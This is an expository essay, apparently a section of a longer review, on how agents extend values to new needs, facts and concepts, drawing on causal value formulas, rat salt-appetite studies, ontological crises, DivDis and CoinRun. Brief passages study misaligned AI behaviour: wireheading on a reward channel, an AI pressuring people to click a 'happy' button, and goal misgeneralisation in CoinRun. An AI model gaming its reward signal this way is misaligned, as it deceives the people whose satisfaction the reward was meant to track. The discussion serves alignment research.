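The traveller who wants an umbrella under falling ash values it for what she expects it to do. If she learned that the ash was hot enough to melt nylon, she would stop wanting the umbrella, even though her taste in umbrellas hadn't changed. If she were badly dehydrated, she might trade the umbrella for a bottle of water that she would have ignored the day before. An agent that knows how value depends on facts and needs can recompute an outcome's value when either changes, without experiencing the outcome first.

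### The difference an outcome makes

De Font-Reaulx gives a formula for computing values from facts. Suppose that in an agent's world model, an outcome o affects other outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on. The value of o is then

V(o) = r(o) + Σ_i Impact(o, x_i),

where r(o) is the basic value of o itself and Impact(o, x) is the difference that o makes to the expected value of x. With ¬ standing for "not", he defines this difference as

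Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x|o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|o)] − [V(x)P(x|¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|¬o)].

The first bracket is what the agent expects from x if o happens, and the second is what it expects if o doesn't happen. The definition simplifies to

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(¬x)] × [P(x|o) − P(x|¬o)],

which is how much x matters, multiplied by how much o changes its probability.

Suppose Miriam, who is considering a flu shot, values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0. The shot would cut her risk from 0.10 to 0.04, but it would also give her a sore arm, which costs 2. It is then worth

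−2 + (−100 − 0) × (0.04 − 0.10) = −2 + 6 = 4.

The shot is worth −2 to Miriam's brother, whose flu risk is 0.04 with or without it. He dislikes flu and sore arms as much as she does, and they rank the shot differently only because it would affect them differently. If a new strain raised Miriam's risk to 0.30 and the shot would cut it to 0.12, the shot would be worth 16 to her. She could work this out before living through such a season.

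The same calculation covers outcomes she has never encountered. If a scorpion in her bedroom would raise her chance of being stung from 0 to 0.05, and she values a sting at −200, the scorpion is worth −10. She doesn't need any previous attitude to scorpions, as long as she knows what they do and how much she minds being stung.

De Font-Reaulx contrasts his formula with the usual calculation in reinforcement learning, which gives the total value that follows from a state. For both Miriam and her brother, the total after the shot is −6, which comes from the sore arm and a 0.04 risk of flu. Without the shot, the total is −10 for her and −4 for him. The formula subtracts the total without the shot from the total with it, so it gives the shot a higher value for Miriam, whom it helps.

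An agent that ranks options by the results of this subtraction can rank a worse option above a better one. Suppose a clinic also offers a newer vaccine, which causes Miriam the same sore arm but cuts her risk to 0.03. Her expected totals are −5 with the new vaccine, −6 with the old one and −10 with neither. She thinks that if she doesn't get the new vaccine, she is equally likely to get the old one or none, which averages −8. If she doesn't get the old one, she expects to get none. The new vaccine is then worth −5 + 8 = 3 and the old one −6 + 10 = 4, so she would rank the old vaccine higher even though the new one is better. She can avoid this by comparing both vaccines with the same alternative. Compared with getting neither, the new one is worth 5 and the old one 4.

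### Correlations and double counting

De Font-Reaulx describes this version of Impact as simplified in two ways. The first concerns the difference between what o causes and what it merely accompanies. Suppose half of a population is frail. A frail person's risk of flu is 0.15 without the shot and 0.06 with it, and everyone else's is 0.05 without it and 0.02 with it. The shot therefore cuts the average risk from 0.10 to 0.04, as it does for Miriam. But if 90 percent of frail people and 10 percent of the others get the shot, flu affects 5.6 percent of vaccinated people and 6 percent of unvaccinated people. Putting those two percentages into the formula would give the shot a value of −2 + 0.4 = −1.6.

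The figures are misleading because learning that a person is vaccinated is evidence that she is frail. De Font-Reaulx corrects this by replacing o with do(o), an operator that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced to represent interventions. The agent imagines setting o to true in its world model without changing the causes of o. For a woman who doesn't know whether she is frail, the probability that she is stays at one half. The risks are then 0.04 and 0.10 again, and the shot is worth 4.

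His second refinement replaces conditional probabilities with the probability that x *would* happen if o *were* to happen, again to ensure that the connection is causal. But in Pearl's framework, a probability given do(o) is already causal, so it isn't obvious how much this adds.

Neither refinement prevents double counting, and De Font-Reaulx doesn't state a condition that would. Suppose flu is worth −60 in itself and always costs Miriam a week's pay, a loss worth another −40. Her total value for flu is then −100, as before. But the shot also affects whether she loses the pay. If she includes both flu and lost pay in the sum, the shot is worth −2 + 6 + 2.4 = 6.4, because she has counted the lost pay twice, once as part of the flu and once by itself.

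She could include only the immediate effects of the shot, but this fails if two of them have a common effect. For example, if the shot might give her a fever that would also keep her off work, the total values of flu and fever would both include the same lost pay. It is safer to add the basic values, not the total values, of all the effects, however remote. Flu itself then contributes 60 × 0.06 = 3.6 and the pay 40 × 0.06 = 2.4, which add up to the correct 6. This still assumes that basic values can be added, as the walker assumed about shade and views.

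### How much of the problem this solves

De Font-Reaulx claims that the causal structure of human values "allows us to solve the value generalization problem", though he also calls his proposal the basis of a solution. The more modest claim is easier to defend because the formula shifts much of the problem to basic values and the world model.

The two models of Ben agreed about tuna and anchovies but valued a scorpion in his bedroom at −50 and +50. If Ben doesn't want to be stung and believes that scorpions sting, the +50 model looks much worse. But it can still fit if Ben is a collector who attaches a large basic value to having a scorpion nearby. To rule this out, an observer has to assume that scorpions have little or no basic value for him. De Font-Reaulx makes the same assumption about being vaccinated. The assumption is very plausible in both cases, but much less so for the tourist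 considering a week in orbit, because she can't evaluate weightlessness itself, as opposed to its effects.

Errors in the world model also change the computed value. De Font-Reaulx considers a man who values smoking because he falsely believes that it has a negligible effect on his health. Suppose his enjoyment is worth 5, and smoking raises his chance of a disease worth −200 by 0.1. Smoking is then worth 5 according to his beliefs and −15 according to the facts. De Font-Reaulx leaves open which value an AI system should act on. The smoker himself would want to know the second value, but he cannot tell from the formula that he has the wrong one.

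Such errors matter more when the choice is close. Miriam should get the shot only if it cuts her risk by more than two percentage points, so a modest mistake about the vaccine could change her decision. De Font-Reaulx's best examples are unprecedented catastrophes, which people confidently expect others to oppose. A catastrophe would destroy so many of the things people value that almost any reasonable estimates give it a negative value. A new technology with both good and bad effects is a harder case, because two people with identical basic values could rank it at opposite ends of their orderings if they expect it to do different things.

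The agent or its observer also needs a way to find the basic values, and De Font-Reaulx suggests inferring them from behaviour. If Miriam gets the shot and believes it cuts her risk by 0.06, she must think flu is worse than −33, since 2/0.06 is about 33. If she believes it cuts her risk by 0.5, flu only has to be worse than −4. An observer therefore needs to know both what she does and what she believes to infer what she values.

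He also quotes Hume's example of a man who exercises to stay healthy and wants health because sickness is painful, but can't say why he hates pain. Once the formula reaches an outcome like pain, it takes the value as given. It also treats that value as fixed, although the basic value of food or warmth to an animal can change within hours.

### Rewards that depend on the body

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer an account of why those values change. They describe an animal's body by a list of variables, such as temperature and glucose level, each with a set point. Juechems and Summerfield also use set points, but Keramati and Gutkin deal only with physiological needs, which researchers can measure independently of the animal's choices.

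They define *drive* as the distance between the body's current state H and its set point:

D(H) = (Σ_i |h_i\* − h_i|ⁿ)^(1/m).

Here h_i is the level of variable i, h_i\* is its set point, and n and m determine how strongly deviations count. If an outcome changes the body by K, its reward is the reduction in drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K).

Suppose salt is the only variable, its set point is 10, and drive is the squared distance from that set point (as the formula gives for one variable if n is 4 and m is 2). Eating two units of salt raises an animal's level by two. For an animal at level 10, this increases the distance from 0 to 2, so the reward is 0 − 4 = −4. For an animal at level 6, it reduces the distance from 4 to 2, so the reward is 16 − 4 = +12.

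Keramati and Gutkin show that with n greater than m and m greater than 1, the model reproduces several features of how real animals behave when they are below their set points. A larger amount of something the animal needs is more rewarding, but with diminishing returns. At level 6, two units of salt are worth 12 and four units are worth 16. The animal therefore avoids risk, preferring a certain two units to an even chance of four or none, which is worth 8 on average. One need can also reduce the reward for meeting another. If the animal at level 6 is also six units short of water, the reward for two units of salt falls from 12 to about 3.2. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour in this way.

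They also prove that maximising reward keeps the body as close as possible to its set point over time, provided the animal discounts later rewards. Without discounting, increases and decreases in drive cancel out. An animal that goes directly from level 6 to level 10 gains 16 in reward. One that first drops to level 2 loses 48 and then gains 64, which also totals 16, even though it came much closer to dying of salt deficiency. If the animal values each later step at 90 percent of the one before, the detour is worth −48 + 57.6 = 9.6, so the direct route is better.

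The definition of reward covers every possible bodily state, including ones the animal has never been in. An animal that learns only by trial and error can't take advantage of this because, as Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge, it has to experience a bodily state to learn whether an action is rewarding there. An animal can't safely find out what an extreme temperature is like, but in their simulations, agents avoided extremes without learning about them. Each agent started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit up or down at a time. An agent was unlikely to take many steps in the same direction by chance, and once it had moved away from the set point and suffered for it, it became less likely to do so again. Among 100,000 agents with 1,500 moves each, the largest deviation was 61 units. The agents had no preference between deviations of 70 and 80, because they had never experienced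 either.

An agent with a model of outcomes can do better. Keramati and Gutkin describe one that learns to predict what it will taste after each action, estimates from the taste how its body will be affected, and calculates how much this would reduce its drive from its current state. If it enters a new bodily state, it can repeat the last calculation with the new levels. It could also evaluate a food it had never eaten if it could tell from the taste or smell what the food would do to its body.

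That estimate replaces K in the formula. An experiment with thirsty animals shows how much the estimate matters. The animals first learned to peck a green key for water. The researchers then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouths of one group and directly to the stomachs of the other. Only the first group began pecking the yellow key, although the water reduced thirst in both groups. Keramati and Gutkin's explanation is that an animal that tastes nothing expects no benefit.

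The estimate can also be too high. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals seek saccharin because its sweetness leads them to expect calories that it doesn't contain. In the salt example, an animal at level 6 that mistook a substitute for two units of salt would value it at 12, even though the substitute would leave the animal's salt level unchanged. Such mistakes are most likely with new foods, because neither evolution nor the animal's experience has had a chance to correct them.

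### Storing a value for each need

Predicting the consequences of every action takes a lot of computation. In *Reward Bases*, Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) propose a way to respond to changing needs with less. In ordinary temporal-difference learning, an agent stores, for each state, a single value that combines food, water and everything else. If the agent becomes thirsty, it can't separate out the part of that value that came from water.

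In their model, reward is instead a weighted sum of components,

r(x) = Σ_i m_i r_i(x),

where r_i(x) is the amount of component i in state x and m_i is how much the agent currently needs it. The agent learns a separate value function V_i for each component, using the usual temporal-difference rule, and combines them only when it has to act:

V(x) = Σ_i m_i V_i(x).

When a need changes, the agent changes the corresponding weight, and the values of all the states it knows change at once. For example, suppose a rat has learned that one lever predicts salt, another predicts sugar and a third predicts nothing. Sweetness always has a weight of 1, while saltiness has a weight of −1 normally and 0.9 when the rat is short of salt.

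| Lever | Stored saltiness | Stored sweetness | Value normally | Value when short of salt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | 3 | 0 | −3 | 2.7 |
| Sugar | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The salt lever moves from last place to second without any new learning. An agent that had stored only the total of −3 could not make this change.

Millidge and colleagues tested the model on a grid of 36 squares with three kinds of reward. An agent explored at random for 1,000 steps and learned a value function for each kind. When the researchers changed the rewards' weights from 1, 1 and 1 to 1, 0.5 and 0, the agent could immediately calculate the new value of every square. An alternative method, the *successor representation*, stores how often the agent can expect to visit each state from every other state. The agent can then combine these figures with any new set of rewards to calculate values.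 On this grid, the method requires 36 × 36 = 1,296 numbers, whereas three value functions require 108.

The saving comes from deciding in advance which components matter. If the agent has no separate value function for iodine, it can't adjust to an iodine shortage. It also has no useful stored values for states it has never visited, so reweighting extends its preferences to new needs but not to new outcomes. The stored values also depend on how the agent behaved while learning them. If it explored at random, it learned what each square is worth to an agent that keeps moving at random. Those values are a reasonable guide to where to go, but not always the best one.

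The model also adds up the components in proportion to their amounts, whereas a body benefits less from each unit as its need is met, so the linear approximation works well only for small amounts. In the salt example, the drive of an animal at level 6 initially falls by 8 per unit of salt. If the animal used 8 as its weight, it would value two units at 16 and eight units at 64. The true rewards are 12 and 0, because eight units would take it to level 14, as far above the set point as it was below.

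There is some evidence that brains keep rewards separate in this way. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of dopamine neurons from a monkey that saw pictures predicting either juice or banana. Some neurons responded more to pictures predicting food and others more to pictures predicting drink, in addition to tracking how much the monkey valued the reward. But the data came from 19 neurons in a single monkey, and Millidge and colleagues call their test preliminary.

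Both models depend on the agent having the right weight or drive for its present state. A rat that has never been short of salt can't have learned how much it would want salt in that state, so either its body must set that weight or drive without learning, or the rat must learn it by tasting salt.

### A cue for disgusting salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational ‘‘Wanting’’*, tested whether rats could compute an outcome's new value without tasting it again. The experiments that Sotala cited had found early signs that they could, but Robinson and Berridge used a cue that the rats could physically approach or avoid.

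The experiment used 12 rats. A metal lever came out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and then a tube squirted a salt solution into the rat's mouth. At 9 percent, the solution was about three times as salty as seawater, and the rats found it disgusting. A second lever with a different sound predicted a sugar solution, and a third lever predicted nothing. The rats' behaviour had no effect on what they received. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

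The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs, furosemide and deoxycorticosterone, which mimic the signals of a severe salt shortage. The rats had never been in this state before. The next day, they presented the levers without any solution, so the rats had no chance to discover that salt now tasted good. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000 percent more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change, which suggests the drugs hadn't simply made them more active or more interested in levers.

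Later that day, the rats received the salt. They licked their lips and paws about 40 times as much as they had before the injections, but tasting it didn't make the lever more attractive. That night, they drank about 21 ml of a weaker salt solution, up from about 3 ml normally. Several days later, once their salt levels had recovered, the lever became partly repulsive again, although they hadn't tasted the 9 percent solution since the day of the test.

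Like the experiments Sotala cited, this result is hard to explain by past rewards alone, whether the rats averaged them or used the temporal-difference rule. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the rats remembered the lever as a sign of the sensation of saltiness, not only of something nasty, and could then evaluate that sensation according to their bodies' state at the time. The researchers acknowledge that learning to approach the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to treat another lever as attractive.

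The result also fits older experiments. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes studies in which rats had encountered a bitter or sour flavour mixed with salt. When the rats became short of salt, they sought out and drank the flavour even when it contained no salt and they hadn't yet tasted salt while deprived of it. They had connected the flavour with salt, and the need for salt increased the flavour's value too.

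Zhang and colleagues represent the effect of the body's state by a factor called κ (kappa), which adjusts a learned value. In one version, the agent adds the logarithm of κ to the learned reward. If the salt lever has a learned reward of −3, a κ of 1 leaves it at −3, while a κ of 400 raises it to about +3. The rats' new state changed the value of the salt lever but not the sugar lever, so each lever needs its own κ. Dayan and Berridge (2014) point out in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that the animal can choose the right κ only if it knows which outcome the cue predicts. They also note that the formula describes the change without explaining how the brain produces it.

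The rats may have had unusual advantages. Salt shortages are common among wild animals, so a response to them has probably evolved. Robinson and Berridge mention a report that Kenyan elephants that have eaten salty rocks in a volcanic cave later follow the smell of the volcano's smoke back to the same mountain. Dayan and Berridge cite an experiment in which rats whose neocortex had been removed still responded appropriately to a new salt appetite. An animal that inherits such a mechanism doesn't need to work out why salt has become valuable. The mechanism wouldn't help a rat with a need that its ancestors had never had. It also depends on knowing what salt tastes like, and these rats already knew the taste when a new need for salt reversed their attitude to it.

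### Actions that wait for a taste

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine studied actions that rats perform to obtain an outcome, such as pressing a lever for food. In the basic design, rats learn the action in one bodily state, and the researchers then change that state. They let only some of the rats taste the outcome in the new state. Finally, they observe how the rats act when the action no longer produces anything, so that the rats can't learn about the outcome during the test.

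Dickinson and Balleine concluded that the change of state isn't enough. Dayan and Berridge report that a rat has to taste the outcome in its new state before the outcome's changed value guides its actions. This process, called *incentive learning*, also applies to salt. Robinson and Berridge cite studies by Dickinson and others in which rats with a new salt appetite didn't pursue actions that had earned them salt until they had tasted salt in that state.

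In an older experiment by Thistlethwaite, rats learned where food and water were in a maze, but only while they were thirsty. The first time they were hungry in the maze, they kept going to the water and ignored the food, even though they knew where it was. After they had eaten there while hungry, they went to the food whenever they were hungry.

A rat that is short of salt for the first time may rush to a lever that predicts salt but fail to perform an action that would get it salt. These findings conflict only if a single system controls both kinds of behaviour.

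### Two explanations

Dayan and Berridge distinguish two kinds of learning. In *Pavlovian* learning, an animal responds to a cue because of what the cue predicts, whether or not the response achieves anything. For example, Robinson and Berridge's rats nibbled a lever that wasn't salty, and nibbling it had never produced salt. In *instrumental* learning, an animal acts because of what the action produces, as Dickinson and Balleine's rats did.

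Both can use a world model. If s is the animal's situation and m is the state of its body, a model-based animal can calculate

V(s, m) = r(s, m) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, s′) r(s′, m) + …,

where T(s, s′) is the probability that situation s′ follows s, and later terms cover situations further ahead. Changed facts alter T, as when a vaccine stops working. Changed needs alter r, as when salt becomes pleasant. The animal then has to know r for a bodily state it has never been in, and the two kinds of experiment give different answers about whether it does.

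According to the first explanation, two systems obtain r in different ways. The Pavlovian system combines a memory of the sensation with the current state of the body, perhaps through innate circuits. The instrumental system relies on memories of how good the outcome was. If all of a rat's memories of intense salt are unpleasant, the instrumental system cannot predict that salt would now be good until the rat tastes some.

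Some evidence about dopamine supports this division. Dayan and Berridge report that drugs that block dopamine receptors leave instrumental incentive learning intact while making Pavlovian cues less attractive. However, dopamine's role in salt appetite is less clear. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a region important for motivation, did not affect salt appetite, though it changed how much water the animals drank.

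The second explanation, which Dayan and Berridge develop from a proposal by Daw, Niv and Dayan, needs only one source of knowledge. The rat can work out that salt should now be good, but it is uncertain because it has never been in this state. The calculation also competes with a habit, a stored value for the action that does not reflect the change. If the more certain of the two controls behaviour, the rat can act on the habit instead of the calculation.

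Suppose pressing the lever has a value of −3 based on habit, with a standard deviation of 1, and +6 based on calculation, with a standard deviation of 4. The habit-based value is more certain, so the rat doesn't press. Tasting the salt confirms the calculated value of +6 and reduces its standard deviation to 0.5. The calculated value is now the more certain one, so the rat starts to press. A Pavlovian response involves less uncertainty because the rat doesn't have to estimate whether its action will produce the salt, so the new value can take effect immediately.

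These explanations make different predictions about what a rat knows before it tastes the salt. If the first is right, the part of its brain that chooses actions has no positive value for salt. If the second is right, the value is there but a habit overrides it, so weakening the habit should let the rat act on the value. Dayan and Berridge regard the question as open and suggest interfering with the connections from the prefrontal cortex to the dopamine system to see whether cues still change in value immediately.

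The division between cues and actions isn't always clear either. Robinson and Berridge mention experiments in which salt shortage directly increased rats' pressing of a lever associated with salt, or made rats return at once to places where they had received salt. They point out that a lever or a place can itself be a cue, so a rat that seems to be acting to get salt may instead be attracted to the lever itself.

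Dayan and Berridge also suggest that an animal's representation of an outcome can lose detail with long training, which they call *defocusing*. A rat might start by expecting watermelon and end up expecting something like "tasty food". If watermelon later makes it ill, the vaguer expectation stays positive, and the rat may keep working for watermelon until it tastes the fruit again. They compare this to the way smelling food one can't identify can still make one hungry. A rat that kept working for this reason could appear to be following a habit while actually using a model that left out the relevant property.

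People can sometimes value an outcome before experiencing it, because others can tell them what it would do. Someone who has just had her first snakebite has never wanted antivenom, and evolution has given her no appetite for it. But if she knows that it would raise her chance of survival from 0.7 to 0.99, she can use de Font-Reaulx's formula to value it above almost anything else available. This works because she already knows that she wants to live, and because antivenom, unlike the salt solution, doesn't have to taste good to be worth having.

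## Extending values when the agent's concepts change

The woman with the snakebite could value antivenom because she wanted to survive and knew what surviving meant. An agent can't calculate values this way if the terms in its preferences stop fitting the world. The landowners in Sotala's example had this problem when aeroplanes arrived. They had to work out what their old preferences had been about before they could extend them to the new situation.

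### Translating a utility function

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) calls this situation an *ontological crisis*. Here, an agent's ontology means the states and objects in its world model. De Blanc imagines an agent that wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, and the agent no longer knows which states it prefers.

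An agent could avoid such crises by valuing only its own sensory inputs, such as the number in a reward channel, because a new model of the world doesn't change what those inputs are. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and an agent that values only its inputs might wirehead. He proposes translating the agent's utility function into the new model instead.

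His method uses a function φ that maps each state of the new model to a state of the old one, or to a probability distribution over several old states. The utility of a new state s is then the average utility of the old states t that it maps to:

U_new(s) = Σ_t φ(t|s) U_old(t).

To find φ, de Blanc also uses a second function that maps old states to new ones. If the pair of functions is good, translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there and translating that result back should give roughly the same answer as predicting with the new model directly. The same should hold in the other direction. De Blanc measures the mismatch with the same kind of divergence that active inference uses for risk, adds it up over all actions and sensor readings in both directions, and looks for the pair of functions with the smallest total.

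He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to be at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best translation he found gives these results (the last column is for a different agent, which valued the four old squares at 0, 1, 2 and 3):

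| New square | Old square it maps to | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if each step right adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The first agent still prefers to be at the right end, as most people would expect. The second agent gives the unfamiliar middle square a value halfway between those of its neighbours, although nobody specified that value.

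The translation is only approximate. If the agent moves right from the new second square, it will certainly reach the third, but predicting through the old model gives the third square a probability of only 0.28 and the fourth 0.72. This error doesn't affect the first agent's goal, because the agent can see when it is at the right end, which makes that square easy to match.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, it requires the agent's sensors and actions to stay the same, and it takes too much computation for large models. His search got stuck on several inferior translations, and he reports the best of ten runs. The example is much easier than the shift from classical to quantum physics that motivated it, because the two corridors have almost the same structure.

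Even with a faster search, φ would depend on how states behave and not on why the agent valued them. Suppose the agent learns that a cat may be asleep under the floor at the right end. If the cat affects neither the agent's movements nor its sensors, a good translation will match the right end, with or without a cat, to the same state in the old model and give both versions a utility of 1. Perhaps the agent should be indifferent to the cat, but we can't tell from the old model, which never contained one. De Blanc ends by suggesting using a single model, assigning utilities to some of its states and having the agent generalise to the rest, which is the value generalisation problem again.

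### Discovering a new consequence

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø studied a simpler change, in which an agent keeps its old concepts and discovers a consequence it had never considered. Their theory, from *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013), restricts how the agent may revise its beliefs.

Suppose a patient thinks a drug has a 0.6 probability of curing her and a 0.4 probability of doing nothing. She then learns that it could also destroy her sense of smell. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't handle this, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities the agent already has in mind. Karni and Vierø's rule, reverse Bayesianism, requires the ratios between the old probabilities to stay the same. If she gives the new consequence a probability of 0.1, the other two must become 0.54 and 0.36, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 2. The rule is called "reverse" because it runs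 an ordinary update backwards. If she later ruled out the loss of smell, she would return to 0.6 and 0.4.

In their framework, a state of the world specifies what every available act would lead to. With two drugs and two possible results, there are 2 × 2 = 4 states. A third possible result raises this to 3 × 3 = 9. The rule fixes the relative probabilities of the four old states, but not the total probability of the five new ones or how to divide it among them.

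The theory also keeps the agent's preferences among gambles on the old consequences, so her utilities for being cured and for no effect can stay at 10 and 0. It doesn't determine u, her utility for losing her sense of smell. The drug's expected utility goes from 6 to 5.4 + 0.1u, so she should prefer the drug to an alternative worth 5 if u is above −4, and the alternative if u is below −4. Two patients could therefore both follow the theory exactly and rank the options differently. Karni and Vierø's later paper, *Awareness of Unawareness* (2017), lets an agent assign probability and utility to consequences she cannot yet describe. This can represent how much she fears surprises in general, but not how bad any particular surprise would be.

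The restriction on beliefs is also disputed. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that becoming aware of a new possibility can justify changing the old ratios. Suppose the patient expected a cure mainly because people who took the drug said they felt better. She then learns that it can cause a few days of euphoria without curing anything. Euphoria would also explain those reports, so she has reason to lower the probability of a cure relative to that of no effect.

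### When features come apart

Armstrong's model splintering occurs when the features that define a goal break down. It covers a wider range of changes, from a car in a new colour to a new theory of physics. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an AXRP podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he calls extending the goal to such situations *concept extrapolation*.

Some concepts have only one plausible successor. For example, physicists kept a recognisable concept of energy when they moved from Newton to Einstein. Other concepts have several plausible successors. Armstrong's example is temperature, which once covered both how hot a day was and how hot it felt. Physics now defines temperature by the relation between energy and entropy, while neuroscience studies the feeling of heat. Someone who has always wanted "a warm house" might therefore want a certain thermometer reading or a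 certain feeling, and these can differ if she has a fever.

In Armstrong's approach, the AI system first detects that features that used to occur together no longer do. It then generates several possible interpretations of its goal, and either chooses among them or acts in a way that does reasonably well on all of them.

In one example, an AI talks to people, who afterwards click a button to say whether they were happy with the conversation. During training, the people who click "happy" are also the people who smile. The AI gets a reward of 1 for each of them, so its reward could depend on either the click or the smile. This doesn't matter as long as the two occur together. But later, some people smile and leave without clicking, and some bored people click at random.

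Suppose the AI can now behave in three ways, with these results:

| Behaviour | People who smile | People who click "happy" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat warmly | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Press people to click | 20% | 90% | 55% |
| Some of each | 70% | 70% | 70% |

To detect that the goal has splintered, Armstrong compares two numbers. The first is how well the AI could do if it knew which candidate was right, averaged over the candidates. It could achieve 0.9 on smiles or 0.9 on clicks, so this number is 0.9. The second is the best it can do with one behaviour for both, which is 0.7. The difference of 0.2 measures how much the ambiguity costs. In training, where smiles and clicks always coincided, the difference was zero. (This calculation gives the two candidates equal weight. Armstrong would give more weight to candidates that are simpler and fit the training data better.)

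If the difference is large enough, the AI can ask whether a person who smiles but doesn't click counts as a success, and a single answer would decide between the two candidates. Without an answer, it can act conservatively and pursue both candidates to some extent. Neither option helps if the real aim was to solve people's problems and the AI never considered that candidate.

Armstrong thinks that finding the right candidate is one of the hardest parts, and harder than choosing it from a list. The number of candidates can be enormous. He describes a classification task in which each image has one digit above another, and the two are either both 0 or both 1. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but a computer could also classify the images by the left curve of the upper zero or by hundreds of other details. Which of these features are worth separating depends on the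 images it receives next. If those include zeros above ones, the useful distinction is between the upper and lower digit. Unlabelled images can therefore show which features vary separately, but not which feature matters.

### Generating candidates from images

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces a method of this kind, called DivDis. The paper illustrates it with a set of training pictures in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier could label every picture correctly by recognising either the animal or the background, and standard training tends to produce whichever classifier is simpler.

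DivDis instead trains one neural network with two or more outputs, called heads. Each head must classify the training pictures correctly, but the heads' predictions must also be statistically independent on a second set of pictures, which has no labels and includes cows on sand. The method requires independence rather than maximum disagreement because a head could disagree with a background classifier on every new picture by always predicting the opposite, and it would still be relying on the background. After training, a person labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the researchers keep the most accurate head.

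One test of DivDis used photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. In training, every waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land. The main measure was worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that a classifier handled worst. DivDis scored 82.4 percent. Two independently trained networks scored 34.8 percent, and using extra labels to choose between them raised this only to 36.0 percent, presumably because both had learned to rely on the background. On another task, where each image combined a handwritten digit with a car or truck, DivDis exceeded 75 percent while existing methods did no better than guessing. A single well-chosen label was enough to find the better head.

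Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, created a similar test called HappyFaces. In the labelled images, smiling faces always have the word "HAPPY" written across them and unsmiling faces have "SAD". An algorithm also receives unlabelled images, some of which combine a smile with "SAD" or an unsmiling face with "HAPPY". It must produce one classifier for expressions and another for words. The company reported that its method scored 92.5 percent when only a tenth of the unlabelled images were mismatched, but a mostly random strategy can score 75 percent. A commenter pointed out that an algorithm could sort the images into four clusters and pair them up in the two ways that fit the labels. That works because the designers built in exactly two features, whereas an agent that meets a new situation doesn't know how many of its concepts will split.

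DivDis's accuracy depends heavily on the share of mismatched images. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested DivDis and a rival method, D-BAT, which trains the second classifier to disagree with the first on every unlabelled image. D-BAT worked best when all of those images were mismatched, and DivDis worked best when half were. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy when the mixture differed from its best one.

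If 10 of 100 unlabelled pictures show a cow on sand or a camel on grass, a perfect animal classifier and a perfect background classifier will disagree on exactly those 10. Two classifiers that disagree on about 50 pictures, as DivDis encourages, can't both be perfect, and D-BAT's target of 100 is even further from 10. Choosing the right amount of disagreement requires knowing roughly how often the features predict different labels, which is hard to know in a new situation.

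Benoit and colleagues also found that switching from the best combination of network and pretraining to the second best could lower the score by up to 20 points. They built unlabelled data on which one type of network succeeded and another did no better than chance, then changed the data to reverse the results. Using more than two candidates did not meaningfully improve the results. They assumed that someone would always pick the best candidate, so these failures came from the step Armstrong considers crucial, getting the right candidate onto the list.

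### A coin that moves

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to an agent that acts. The game CoinRun is a simple platform game with monsters and lava, in which the agent is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin is always at the far right. When researchers move it, standard agents keep running right, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

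Armstrong and colleagues trained a standard agent on 100,000 such levels. They then let an agent with their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) explore, without rewards, 50 levels where the coin was placed randomly. ACE compared images from these levels with the training images and produced two candidate reward functions, one for going right and one for getting the coin. A person could look at an example of success under each and choose the coin. The agent then practised in the new levels for 100,000 steps, using its own estimate of the chosen reward. A "prudent" version maximised the average of the two candidates without human help.

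The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves and jumps right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe this as more than a fourfold improvement over the standard agent, meaning that the margin over the random agent rose from 3.63 to 16.20 percentage points. The ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Unlike the standard agent, it also practised in the new levels, so some of its advantage could have come from learning to handle them. A control agent that practised there with the wrong reward function would have helped to rule this out. But the agents' behaviour suggests that the goal did change. In one level, both agents jumped past the coin. The standard agent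 then kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent went back.

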